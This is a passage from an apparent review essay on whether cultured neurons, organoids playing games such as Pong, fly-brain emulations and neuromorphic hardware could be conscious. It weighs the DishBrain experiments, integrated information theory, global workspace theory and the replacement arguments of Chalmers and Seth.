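3. If the paddle met the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second.
4. If the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random times and places, at twice the voltage. After a four-second pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

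The team assigned patches of the chip as motor regions to control the paddle. The neurons there were not specially suited to that task, so most cultures would have to reorganise their activity to play well. Uneven activity would have sent the paddle straight to one side, so the software helped by scaling both regions towards the same firing rate. But no part of the software learned from the game, so any lasting improvement had to come from the cells.

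In earlier pilot versions, the software sometimes counted its own stimulation as neural firing, which may be why chips without neurons had seemed to play well. The team therefore made the software ignore its recordings whenever it sent a pulse.

### Why random pulses might teach a culture anything

The feedback contained no food or other obvious reward, so it isn't clear why a culture should learn from it. The team's answer came from the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who was one of the authors. According to this principle, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings tends to avoid signals that are improbable given its internal model of the world. The theory's name for this improbability is surprise, and it has an exact definition:

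surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the signal. If a pulse is equally likely to arrive at any of eight electrodes, p is 1/8 and the pulse's location carries 3 bits of surprise. If all eight electrodes always pulse together, the location carries none. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise. A system can lower it by improving its model, or by acting so that the signals it receives match what the model predicts.

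A DishBrain culture can't learn to predict random pulses, so it can avoid the surprise only by hitting the ball. Kagan and colleagues therefore expected the cultures to settle into firing patterns that kept the paddle in the ball's path.

To check the theory, the team measured how unpredictable the neurons' firing was, as a stand-in for average surprise. The firing was less unpredictable during play than at rest, and became more unpredictable after the random pulses, as they had predicted. But when they replaced the random pulses with silence, the firing after a miss became even more unpredictable, although the cultures learned less. The team says the results support the theory but are not conclusive.

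Kagan and colleagues also describe a simpler mechanism. Fast, regular pulses after a hit may strengthen the connections that had just been active, while random pulses after a miss may disrupt them. Only connections that produce hits would then survive, so the culture would play better even if it had no model of the ball and no tendency to avoid anything.

### How much the cultures improved

In the main experiment's 399 sessions, the team compared the average rally length (hits per miss) in the first five minutes with that in the remaining fifteen. Rallies grew significantly longer with mouse and human neurons, but not with chips that contained only liquid, a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle, or cultures whose firing moved the paddle but which received no signals. Kidney cells, which don't fire, showed no learning either.

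The human cultures' average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains across sessions, calculated from the paper's test statistic (t = 10.44 over 138 sessions). The mouse cultures gained less by the same measure. At that size, the human cultures' gain is hard to dismiss as noise, although the 138 sessions came from only 11 cultures and so are not all independent. Part of the gain was recovery from a bad start, because the human cultures did worse than the empty chips in the first five minutes. They later overtook every control group, so recovery can't explain the whole gain.

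The cultures still did not play well. In the main text, the team reports no significant difference between human cultures and empty chips in long rallies, defined as those with more than three hits. The cultures also seemed to start over at each session, with no robust sign of learning from one day to the next.

A follow-up experiment of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses. Others had silence after a miss and no special signal after a hit. For the rest, the ball bounced off the back wall after a miss, so they could still sense the ball but nothing marked success or failure. Only the cultures given pulses improved over time. Those that had silence also did better than those with no feedback, but by a smaller margin than the cultures given pulses did.

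Kagan and colleagues did not test cultures that received exactly the same stimulation as a playing culture, but at times unrelated to their own performance. If those cultures also improved, the cause would be the stimulation and not the link between action and consequence. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of stimulation differed between their conditions, and they recommend experiments that decouple stimulation from the game. Until someone does such an experiment, the phrase "apparent learning" in their abstract is a good description.

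### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. When a culture misses the ball, the random pulses change how its neurons fire, and over several minutes it may come to miss less often. The electrodes can detect both changes, so researchers can fairly easily show that a culture meets this definition.

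These recordings can't show whether the pulses felt bad, or felt like anything. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's spelling also responds and adapts to input, but nobody concludes from this that it feels anything.

Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 authors, most of them neuroscientists. The letter described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* to charges that they had used unsupported terms to oversell the work and attract the media, overlooked earlier research, and risked basing ethical debates on a misunderstanding.

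Their main defence is that they used "sentience" as a technical term and meant it to be deflationary. In work on the free energy principle, "surprise" refers to a logarithm and "beliefs" to probability distributions, and neither implies that anything is startled or convinced. They also point out that they defined the word in the paper, and that researchers have at least 71 definitions of intelligence.

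They used the word consistently, but that doesn't make it a good choice. Most people who see "exhibit sentience" in a title will think of feelings unless they know the technical definition. Pointing to the many definitions of intelligence doesn't justify the choice either, because the word that matters for suffering is "sentience". Still, the paper's results don't depend on the word, so critics can reject it and accept the evidence of learning. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones did roughly that when she told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were scientifically important but "simple" circuit responses.

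The two sides agreed that the field needed clearer language. Kagan and colleagues proposed that papers include glossaries for now and that researchers later agree on shared definitions. Seth instead avoids the word "sentience" because it so easily causes confusion.

Kagan has since moved towards narrower terms. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) rank systems by how they process information. A later paper from Cortical Labs and Honda uses "third-order" for a system whose past outputs help to change how it responds to its next input. A culture that learns could qualify as third-order without anyone having to decide whether it feels. As the title indicates, the condition is only necessary, so a system that meets it might still not be an agent.

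### From DishBrain to the CL1

Cortical Labs has since turned DishBrain into a commercial product called the CL1. It keeps human neurons alive on a chip with about 60 usable electrodes and connects them to software. Researchers can rent time on units in Melbourne over the internet.

Reports disagree about how many neurons a CL1 contains. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) gives about 800,000, while *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), an earlier review from the same Dresden group, gives about 8 million. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), from Cortical Labs and Honda, gives the most detailed account. Each mixed chip received 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons, and purely cortical cultures received only the cortical ones.

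The figure of 200,000 is therefore the best documented, though it applies to those chips and counts the cells initially placed on them, not those that survived. The 800,000 figure matches the number of mouse cells on a DishBrain chip, so it may come from that older system. Eight million is exactly ten times 800,000 and looks like an error. Other CL1 cultures may be larger, but no single figure applies to all of them.

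Cortical Labs has also demonstrated a CL1 culture playing the shooting game Doom and another connected to a robot dog. It has racks of CL1s in Melbourne and Singapore and a 15-unit system called HIVE. HIVE would contain 3 million neurons at 200,000 per unit, or 12 million at 800,000 per unit. But these neurons would form 15 separate cultures unless cells in different units can affect one another.

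Sixty electrodes can't carry a picture of a Doom room with enemies in it, so software has to choose a few facts to send, such as the direction of an enemy. The software also turns the culture's firing into moves. Doom looks far more impressive than Pong, but a demonstration can't show how much the neurons contributed unless someone also runs the same software without them, or with their signals scrambled.

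The commercial interest is part of a wider research programme called organoid intelligence, which Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues, including Kagan and Muotri, set out in 2023. Its supporters want to use organoids as parts of computers because living neurons need little energy and rewire themselves as they learn. The overview *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) calls the capabilities of organoids "still speculative".

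The energy saving is also some way off. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1s and found that a typical unit drew about 23 watts, while a whole human brain uses only 10 to 20. Most of a CL1's power presumably goes into keeping the cells alive and communicating with them. If the programme succeeds, laboratories will have a commercial reason to make living networks larger, longer-lived and better at learning, and some of those changes could matter for consciousness.

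### How much of the work the software did

Zhou and colleagues come closest to isolating what the neurons contribute. Their cultures steered a simulated agent around a grid of 36 squares to find food. Software classified the direction in which the smell of food was strongest as left, ahead, or right-or-behind, and sent this to the culture as slow, medium or fast pulses in the middle of the chip. It then counted spikes in three outer regions, and the most active region determined whether the agent turned left, turned right or moved forward.

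The task is therefore much simpler than it sounds, because the signal already contained the right answer. The culture only had to link three pulse rates to three places on the chip. But the software could not make that link itself, since its rules stayed fixed during each trial and the same pulses went to every input electrode.

The team tried 1,296 combinations of settings over more than 4,000 hours. In the best 1% of configurations in the final test, the share of moves that matched the signal rose from 39% to 53% over five short episodes (guessing would give 33%). Chips without cells stayed at about 10% or below. When the team shuffled which region controlled which move, the trend disappeared on average.

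Some of the rise may be luck, because the team picked those configurations for their high scores. In the best 10%, the share rose only from 35% to 42%, and in the worst 1% it fell. Shuffling the regions doesn't rule out luck, since it would also destroy a pattern that had arisen by chance. But Zhou and colleagues report that the best settings also produced learning in other cultures.

With the same number of practice steps, the cultures also outperformed a small artificial neural network, by 18% in one test and 25% in another. The network needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. This suggests that living neurons can learn from little practice, but the comparison was with a program that also had to learn the rule from scratch, and a programmer could write that rule in three lines.

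Conventional software did more in the Dresden experiment, where a single culture helped to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Schottlender and colleagues shrank each image to 16 blocks and sent each block to its own electrode. Before giving the culture any feedback, they trained a decoder, a program that learned which responses went with which digit. The best method was 91.9% accurate before feedback and reached 95.6% once feedback began, so the culture's learning could account for at most 3.7 percentage points.

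Those figures also come from the best session of the method the researchers tried most often, and every other method did worse after feedback began. With four symbols instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The clearest warning comes from organoids that sorted Braille letters. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025), in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, slid a touch sensor over all 26 letters and converted each reading into a pattern of electrical pulses. They sent the pattern to human forebrain organoids about half a millimetre across, which the company FinalSpark keeps in Switzerland and rents out over the internet. A conventional classifier then tried to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each of eight electrodes.

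The classifier was right 61% of the time on average with the responses of one organoid, and 83% of the time with the combined responses of three. Guessing would be right less than 4% of the time. But when Liu and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the pattern of pulses directly, it was right 82% of the time. A single organoid therefore lost much of the information in the pulses, while three together roughly preserved it.

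Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids still helped, because the three-organoid system stayed more accurate when they added errors to the data. Under one kind of error, its accuracy stayed at 83%, while the direct method's fell to 55%. However, they added the errors to the organoids' spike counts when testing the organoid system and to the pulse settings when testing the direct method, so the organoids never received a faulty signal. The organoid system also had three separate copies of the response, which may explain much of the difference.

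The organoids also received no feedback and did not have to learn, so they worked more like a sensor than like a reader of Braille. The Dresden review describes work led by Tal Sharf at UC Santa Cruz on organoids that learn from feedback in a closed loop. Such experiments matter more for theories of consciousness than the Braille scores do, because they combine an organoid's structure with DishBrain's ability to act.

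### What the theories make of a culture that plays

One of Croxford and Bayne's objections to consciousness in organoids is that the tissue lacks sensory input and motor output. A culture playing a game in a closed loop has a crude form of both, which answers that objection. It also partly meets their requirement that some part of the system use its activity as a representation. The agent improved at the food-finding task, which required the cells near the outer electrodes to respond differently to fast and slow pulses in the middle. This is a very minimal kind of representation, but nobody has shown even that much in an isolated cortical organoid.

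On present evidence, the culture doesn't meet the conditions of global workspace theory. Its "sensory" and "motor" regions are just labels for groups of electrodes, and the cells beneath them aren't specialised processors like the visual and motor areas of a brain. Kagan and colleagues did find that the two motor regions were more often active separately during play than at rest, which could be the beginning of a division of labour. But only one kind of information ever entered the culture, so there was no competition for access to a workspace.

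The biological views split as they do over cortical organoids, because the neurons are alive but have no brainstem. Whether the culture has a body depends on the definition. Kagan and colleagues call a culture embodied if its activity changes its environment and it receives feedback about the change. For Seth, what matters is whether a system regulates the conditions of its own survival. Playing Pong doesn't affect those conditions, because a pump or a technician feeds the cells whether or not they hit the ball.

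The DishBrain cells could not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half, probably because the chip warmed up and liquid evaporated. This threatened the culture's survival, but no signal in the game indicated the danger, and no move of the paddle could have helped.

### An argument from integrated information theory

Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, argue that DishBrain could be conscious. They consider four kinds of theory and conclude that only IIT allows for this. In the game, the neurons fire, respond to the ball, adjust to unpredictable feedback, and play better when they receive more detailed information. Montoya and Montoya infer from this that the culture integrates information and that its Φ is above zero. Under IIT, any system with Φ above zero is conscious, so they conclude that the culture shows signs of consciousness.

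Montoya and Montoya's argument doesn't support their conclusion, though the conclusion may be right if IIT is. They never calculate Φ, and it can't be inferred from firing or learning. A purely feedforward network could fire and learn with a Φ of zero, so Φ depends on whether the neurons are connected in loops.

They almost certainly are, since cultured neurons form dense connections in every direction. But that was true before the game began, so a culture that has never played Pong would qualify on the same grounds. Montoya and Montoya also reject a rival theory, on which consciousness depends on feedback between brain areas, because they think such feedback is "very limited" in the culture. If they are right, they should expect the culture's integrated information to be limited as well, which weakens their own case.

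They go further and claim, without evidence, that Φ is high. Even a correct argument that Φ is above zero would show very little, since that would be true of almost any matter. They also treat each round of the game as one experience. Under IIT, however, a system's physical structure at each moment determines its experience, and the rules of a game running on an external computer do not.

Only IIT still flags the culture, and only weakly, as it does almost any network with dense feedback loops. Teaching the culture a game would change this only if it rewired the neurons into a more integrated network, and game scores don't measure integration.

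### Could the random pulses be unpleasant?

DishBrain's designers chose a stimulus that they expected the culture to avoid, which raises a question about suffering that an undisturbed organoid doesn't. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) argues that, if the designers' own assumptions about the brain are right, the design may cause artificial suffering, and it recommends caution.

Kagan and colleagues set the random pulses at a higher voltage to force neurons to fire and be "even more disruptive". The cultures then changed their activity in ways that made the pulses less frequent. When animals do something similar, researchers such as Panksepp take it as evidence that the stimulation feels bad. Schottlender and colleagues used similar feedback and call it punishment.

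But the word "punishment" describes what the experimenter intends. Zhou and colleagues also stimulate their cultures at random after a bad move, but call it "plasticity inducing" feedback, meaning it encourages connections to change. If that description is right, the culture may not be avoiding anything. Marbles on a shaken tray end up in the hollows without disliking the shaking, because they keep moving until they reach a place where it no longer dislodges them.

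Both accounts predict that cultures will get better at Pong, so improvement isn't evidence for one over the other. The free energy principle doesn't settle the question either. A pulse that is surprising in the technical sense is improbable, and improbable events can be pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Inferring suffering from surprise would require a further theory on which failed predictions feel bad. Seth's account comes close, but it ties feelings to predictions about the state of a living body, whereas DishBrain's signals concerned the ball in the game.

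The pulses are also unlikely to cause suffering through physical harm. In pilot tests, cells survived an hour of stimulation at up to 3,000 millivolts, twenty times the voltage of the random pulses, and their spontaneous activity did not change significantly afterwards. The culture has no pain-sensing neurons, no known emotional circuits and no brainstem. The chance that the pulses hurt seems very small, and smaller than the chance of pain in the assembloid that included pain-sensing tissue.

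The better reason for caution is what laboratories might add. Zhou and colleagues note that feedback could be given with neurotransmitters instead of electrical pulses. In an animal, some of these chemicals help to signal reward and regulate mood. Dripping one onto cortical neurons would not by itself create a feeling. But if a laboratory grew the cells that normally release these chemicals, connected them to the rest of the culture and let them respond to success and failure, the culture would have part of the system that makes outcomes matter to an animal. It would then be harder to dismiss the word "punishment" as a figure of speech when describing the culture's feedback.

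## Brain emulations in software and on brain-like hardware

A brain emulation contains no living cells, unlike organoids, grafts and chip cultures. In principle, though, it could have a complete set of brain regions, memories, senses and a simulated body, all of which a culture in a dish lacks. Nobody has yet built such an emulation of any animal. Researchers have come closest with the fruit fly, and in March 2026 a San Francisco company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain.

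### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three tasks. Researchers have to record the activity of a living brain, map its structure after the animal's death, and build a working model that they can connect to a body and an environment.

The structural map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. To make one, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The corrections alone took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

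A connectome lacks much of the information needed to model a brain, including the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how readily each neuron fires. Recordings from living animals can supply some of these values, but researchers often have to guess the rest.

A fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows how much a simple guess can achieve. It treats each neuron as a single point. Incoming signals push the neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same resting level, threshold and delay, and they set the strength of each connection as

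w = s × n × k

where s is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, n is the number of synapses on the map, and k is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error. If k were 0.3 millivolts, for example, a connection with 20 excitatory synapses would push the receiving neuron's voltage up by about 6 millivolts. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that start feeding became active too, as they do in a real fly.

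### How much detail is enough

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it gives the right outputs because it reproduces the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

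A model can be detailed in some respects and crude in others. The table condenses the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use and adds a column for Shiu's fly model.

| Feature | Crude | Intermediate | Most detailed | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented | Statistical rules drawn from real brains | Complete, verified connectome | Connectome of the brain |
| Neurons | Units that don't spike | Single points that spike | Several compartments per neuron | Single points that spike |
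| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory, or finer classes | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Synapses change strength | Connections also grow and disappear | None |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond) | None | One or several chemicals | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster | Fine enough for spikes |

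Nobody knows which of these details a faithful emulation needs. Researchers can test which ones matter for behaviour by adding a feature and checking whether the model gets better at predicting recordings it was not fitted to, or the effects of silencing particular neurons. They can't use this method to find out which details matter for consciousness. Even if a model without any metabolism predicted every movement a fly makes, that would not affect Seth's argument that the metabolism itself matters.

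### From worms to mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have about ten complete maps of its nervous system. Models that connect those neurons to a simulated body reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviours. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. The largest share recorded in any animal was about 80% of the brain, in young zebrafish, and most such recordings are too slow to detect individual spikes.

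Maps of the adult fly's neurons now extend beyond the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes one, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Sensory neurons in one part of the body mostly influence muscles in the same part, through short loops that a model of the brain alone leaves out. The neurobiologist Rachel Wilson, who helped make the map, compares earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons, followed in *Cell* on 3 September.

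Emulations of mammal brains are much further off. The largest detailed map of mouse cortex covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have mapped a similar volume of human cortex but have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole mouse brain at the resolution such maps require would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain would take up more than 2,000 times as much.

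Computing speed is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with a simplified model of every neuron would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern chip is fast enough but doesn't have enough memory. Some teams have run networks of nearly human size on supercomputers, but these don't emulate anyone's brain, because they used simplified neurons and the teams had no complete human wiring map to copy.

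### The embodied fly

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covers an announcement by Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In a video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. According to Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross attributed these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is essentially the model by Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The body is a computer model with 87 joints that another laboratory had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.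 It then calculates the brain's response and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Those commands move the body, and its new position changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, feeds or cleans itself, but separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, coordinate its legs. The team used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that a fly has, and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. A published model of the fly's visual system also feeds signals into the brain, but Eon describes these as somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect behaviour. The simulated fly has no hunger and largely lacks hormones and learning.

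Two weeks later, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team showed that the walking proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts how they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, trained another network to translate between the two, and got the body to walk. Srinivas Turaga, whose group models fly brains, thinks a random network might do as well in Eon's set-up, and the company had not published enough detail for anyone to check. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly, from Turaga's group, that walks and flies realistically without a brain map. Shiu accepted that Eon's fly is not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

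The evidence for the brain model comes mainly from Shiu's earlier tests of feeding and grooming circuits, which involved no body. These tests show that wiring alone explains a surprising amount of what some circuits do, but not that the model reproduces the state of a whole fly brain, which also depends on hunger, arousal and recent experience.

The male fly's map prompted many similar demonstrations by hobbyists. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a graduate student put the fly model into the video game Minecraft two days after the map was published, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, others had it play Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these projects don't run a full loop from sensation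 to movement. In some, a flexible trained program produces the behavior and the connectome is "beside the point".

### Workspace theory and a faithful copy

A faithful emulation of a conscious human brain would have the same specialised processes, competition for a limited workspace, ignition and broadcast as the original. If those functions are enough for consciousness regardless of what carries them out, the emulation meets workspace theory's conditions, and the theory flags it in the strongest sense. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that ordinary computers seem able to provide such functions.

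An emulation might not need much detail to have a global workspace. Workspace theories concern which information reaches which processes, and a model could reproduce that without representing every molecule. It would also have to reproduce arousal, however. An emulation with a perfect wiring map but no neuromodulation could fall into a sleep-like state, as the isolated cortex of the hemispherotomy patients did, and might then show plenty of activity without any sustained broadcast.

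No one has shown that existing fly models meet the conditions of global workspace theory. Nobody has established that real flies have a global workspace, and in Eon's fly the visual signals barely compete with other signals. The reason to flag this research under workspace theory is what it might eventually produce.

### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

Under IIT, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the physical machine that runs it, not on its behaviour or software. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch wrote in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer simulating a brain would no more be conscious than a computer simulating a giant star would bend space-time around itself. However, they only suspected that the computer's own circuits would score low by IIT's measure.

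*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) works through a case small enough to calculate, and *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) goes through it again with the main numbers. The system to be simulated has four units, P, Q, R and S, which are each on or off and affect one another in loops. The units have 16 possible joint states, so a table with 16 rows can specify which state follows each one.

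The computer that simulates P, Q, R and S has 117 units. Four store the current states of P, Q, R and S. Others hold the table of state transitions, look up the next state, and keep the result until a clock allows the four stored values to change. The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of the original system. Apart from that delay, both go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

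The four original units form a single complex, IIT's term for a set of units that counts as one conscious system, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. A single part that affects other units but isn't affected by any of them, such as a clock, can be enough to bring a whole circuit's φ to zero.

The researchers then replaced the original system with four units that follow a different rule and have a very different causal structure. To simulate the new system, the computer needed only a new table, and its own fragments stayed much the same. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), by proponents of IIT, calls such a computer an aggregate of "dust". On this view, the fragments have some experience, but it is trivial and unrelated to the simulated brain, so a computer emulating a person in pain would not feel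 that pain.

IIT can also be applied to units larger than individual components and to slower timescales, provided each larger unit is integrated in its own right. The computer could perhaps be treated as four large units, each updating once every eight steps, but Marshall and colleagues report that its parts don't group in a way that matches the system it simulates. It also has bottlenecks, central pathways that signals must pass through, and these prevent a large complex from forming at any scale.

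Findlay and colleagues argue that adding memory and circuits would let the computer simulate anything, including a brain, but would leave its causal structure just as fragmented. They infer this from the computer's design, because nobody can calculate Φ for a real processor with billions of components. They therefore say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate our neurons without replicating our experience. Still, IIT's supporters are far more confident about an ordinary computer than about a dish of neurons, because they know how the computer's parts connect.

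The example is a calculation within IIT, so it isn't independent evidence for the theory. Some critics see the result as a reason to doubt IIT. Those who use the "unfolding argument" hold that any network with loops has a feedforward equivalent that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. IIT can count the looped network as conscious while counting the feedforward one as unconscious, though no behavioural test could distinguish them. These critics conclude that IIT is either false or untestable. IIT's defenders reply that scientists can also use evidence from inside the brain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) treats the dispute as unresolved.

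### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that a silicon brain could be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. It starts from a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces all of a person's neurons with chips, one at a time, without ever changing the person's behaviour.

If the resulting silicon brain has no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one neuron ended it, but a single neuron seems far too small a difference to have that effect. If the experience faded instead, the person might, halfway through, see a dull pink where they once saw bright red, while sincerely insisting that the red was as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that the experience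 would stay the same throughout.

In another version, a switch passes control of the body back and forth between the original brain and a silicon duplicate. If the two had different experiences, the colours the person sees would change with every flip of the switch. The person could never mention the change, because both systems produce the same behaviour.

Seth relies on several critics to answer this. Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on living material, replacing that material would change the person's experience, and we shouldn't expect them to notice. Experience can change without the person being aware of the change, and psychologists have shown that people miss surprisingly large changes in what they see.

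Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao instead reject the starting assumption. A neuron's activity depends on its metabolism, on electric fields in the surrounding tissue and on very precise timing. New functions also evolved on top of old ones, so one part of a cell often does several jobs. A chip that copied only the neuron's firing would eventually change how the brain works and how the person behaves. This is a good objection to the claim that the surgeon could succeed with realistic chips, but it doesn't settle what would happen if the chips were perfect. For that case, a biological theorist needs Block's reply.

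IIT's supporters can agree with Chalmers about some silicon brains. If each chip had the same causal powers and connections as the neuron it replaced, the brain would keep its causal structure. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that such a brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. IIT's supporters disagree with Chalmers when a conventional computer simulates the network instead. Chalmers thinks the emulation keeps the relevant organisation, because the stored value for one simulated neuron really causes changes in those for others. Under IIT, that is not enough, because the causation occurs among the computer's components, whose causal structure differs from the brain's.

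Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, challenges IIT on this point with variations on the replacement story in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In these, one small computer takes over the work of ten neurons, then of a thousand, and finally of all of them. Under IIT, the person's consciousness would at some stage shrink to almost nothing, even though they would still describe sunsets as vividly as ever. IIT's supporters accept this, because they think two systems can behave the same way but differ in what they experience.

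Their answer is consistent, but it raises a problem for testing theories of consciousness, including IIT, because scientists test them against what people report. If reports can continue unchanged after experience has gone, we need a reason to trust them in ordinary people. Marshall and colleagues suggest that evolution tended to produce integrated brains, so behaviour and experience go together in humans even though they don't in computers. That explanation is reasonable, but nobody could confirm it by asking the patient in Shanahan's story, who would give the same reply with or without experience.

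### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips come closer to the case on which IIT's supporters and Chalmers agree, because their circuits work in parallel and signal one another directly. If the circuits are connected in loops, like the neurons they stand for, they could form a single large complex.

Under IIT, the same emulation could therefore go from nearly unconscious to conscious when its owner moved it from a server to a different kind of chip. Its memories, behaviour and answers to questions might not change at all. Anyone applying IIT would have to examine the circuit diagram, because reading the program would be of little use.

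Hardware labelled "neuromorphic" may not have the right structure. Some of these machines use fairly ordinary processors, and on some chips many simulated neurons take turns on one shared circuit. These designs may have the same bottlenecks that keep conventional computers fragmented. Chips that use continuous electrical currents to imitate individual neurons are better candidates.

Nobody has yet calculated Φ for a neuromorphic machine large enough to be interesting. Marshall and colleagues propose to start with a small model of one, first alone and then while it simulates another system. They list three possible results. The hardware might have hardly any causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the system it simulates, or a rich structure that matches it. In the second case, the machine would be conscious according to IIT, but we could learn nothing about its experience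 from the emulated person's words. The lack of bottlenecks that makes these chips more promising also makes Φ much harder to calculate. For now, IIT flags these chips because nobody can rule out that they would be conscious.

The change of hardware matters less to biological theorists. A neuromorphic chip doesn't take in food, repair itself or grow, so someone who thinks consciousness requires life has no reason to treat it differently from a laptop. Seth does think artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. He is somewhat less confident in ruling out consciousness in analogue chips because what they do, like what brains do, depends partly on their physical material.

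### Why Seth and Searle doubt simulated brains

Seth's comparison with simulated rain rests on the more general claim that a simulation is guaranteed to have the property it simulates only if that property is a matter of computation. Chess meets this condition, so a computer that simulates chess really plays it, but rain does not. Some people answer that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth points out that this assumes a simulated person can feel anything.

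He also draws on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Ordinary software is immortal because it outlives any particular machine and gives the same result on the next one. This requires computers to use energy constantly correcting small errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains run on so little energy that they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, the computation may be inseparable from the tissue that performs it. This is a good reason to think that brains and computers compute differently, but it doesn't settle whether the difference matters for experience.

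Seth's more positive argument is that living things continually produce themselves. A cell makes its own parts and maintains its own boundary, whereas a car factory or a computer makes things other than itself. He links this to experience through the brain's regulation of the body, as he does in his theory of emotion. The link is plausible for hunger or fear, but it is harder to see why a visual experience should depend on whether a system makes its own proteins.

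The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term "biological naturalism", gave a different reason. He argued that a program only manipulates symbols according to their form, and that their meaning comes from the people who use them. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rule book, without understanding any of his answers.

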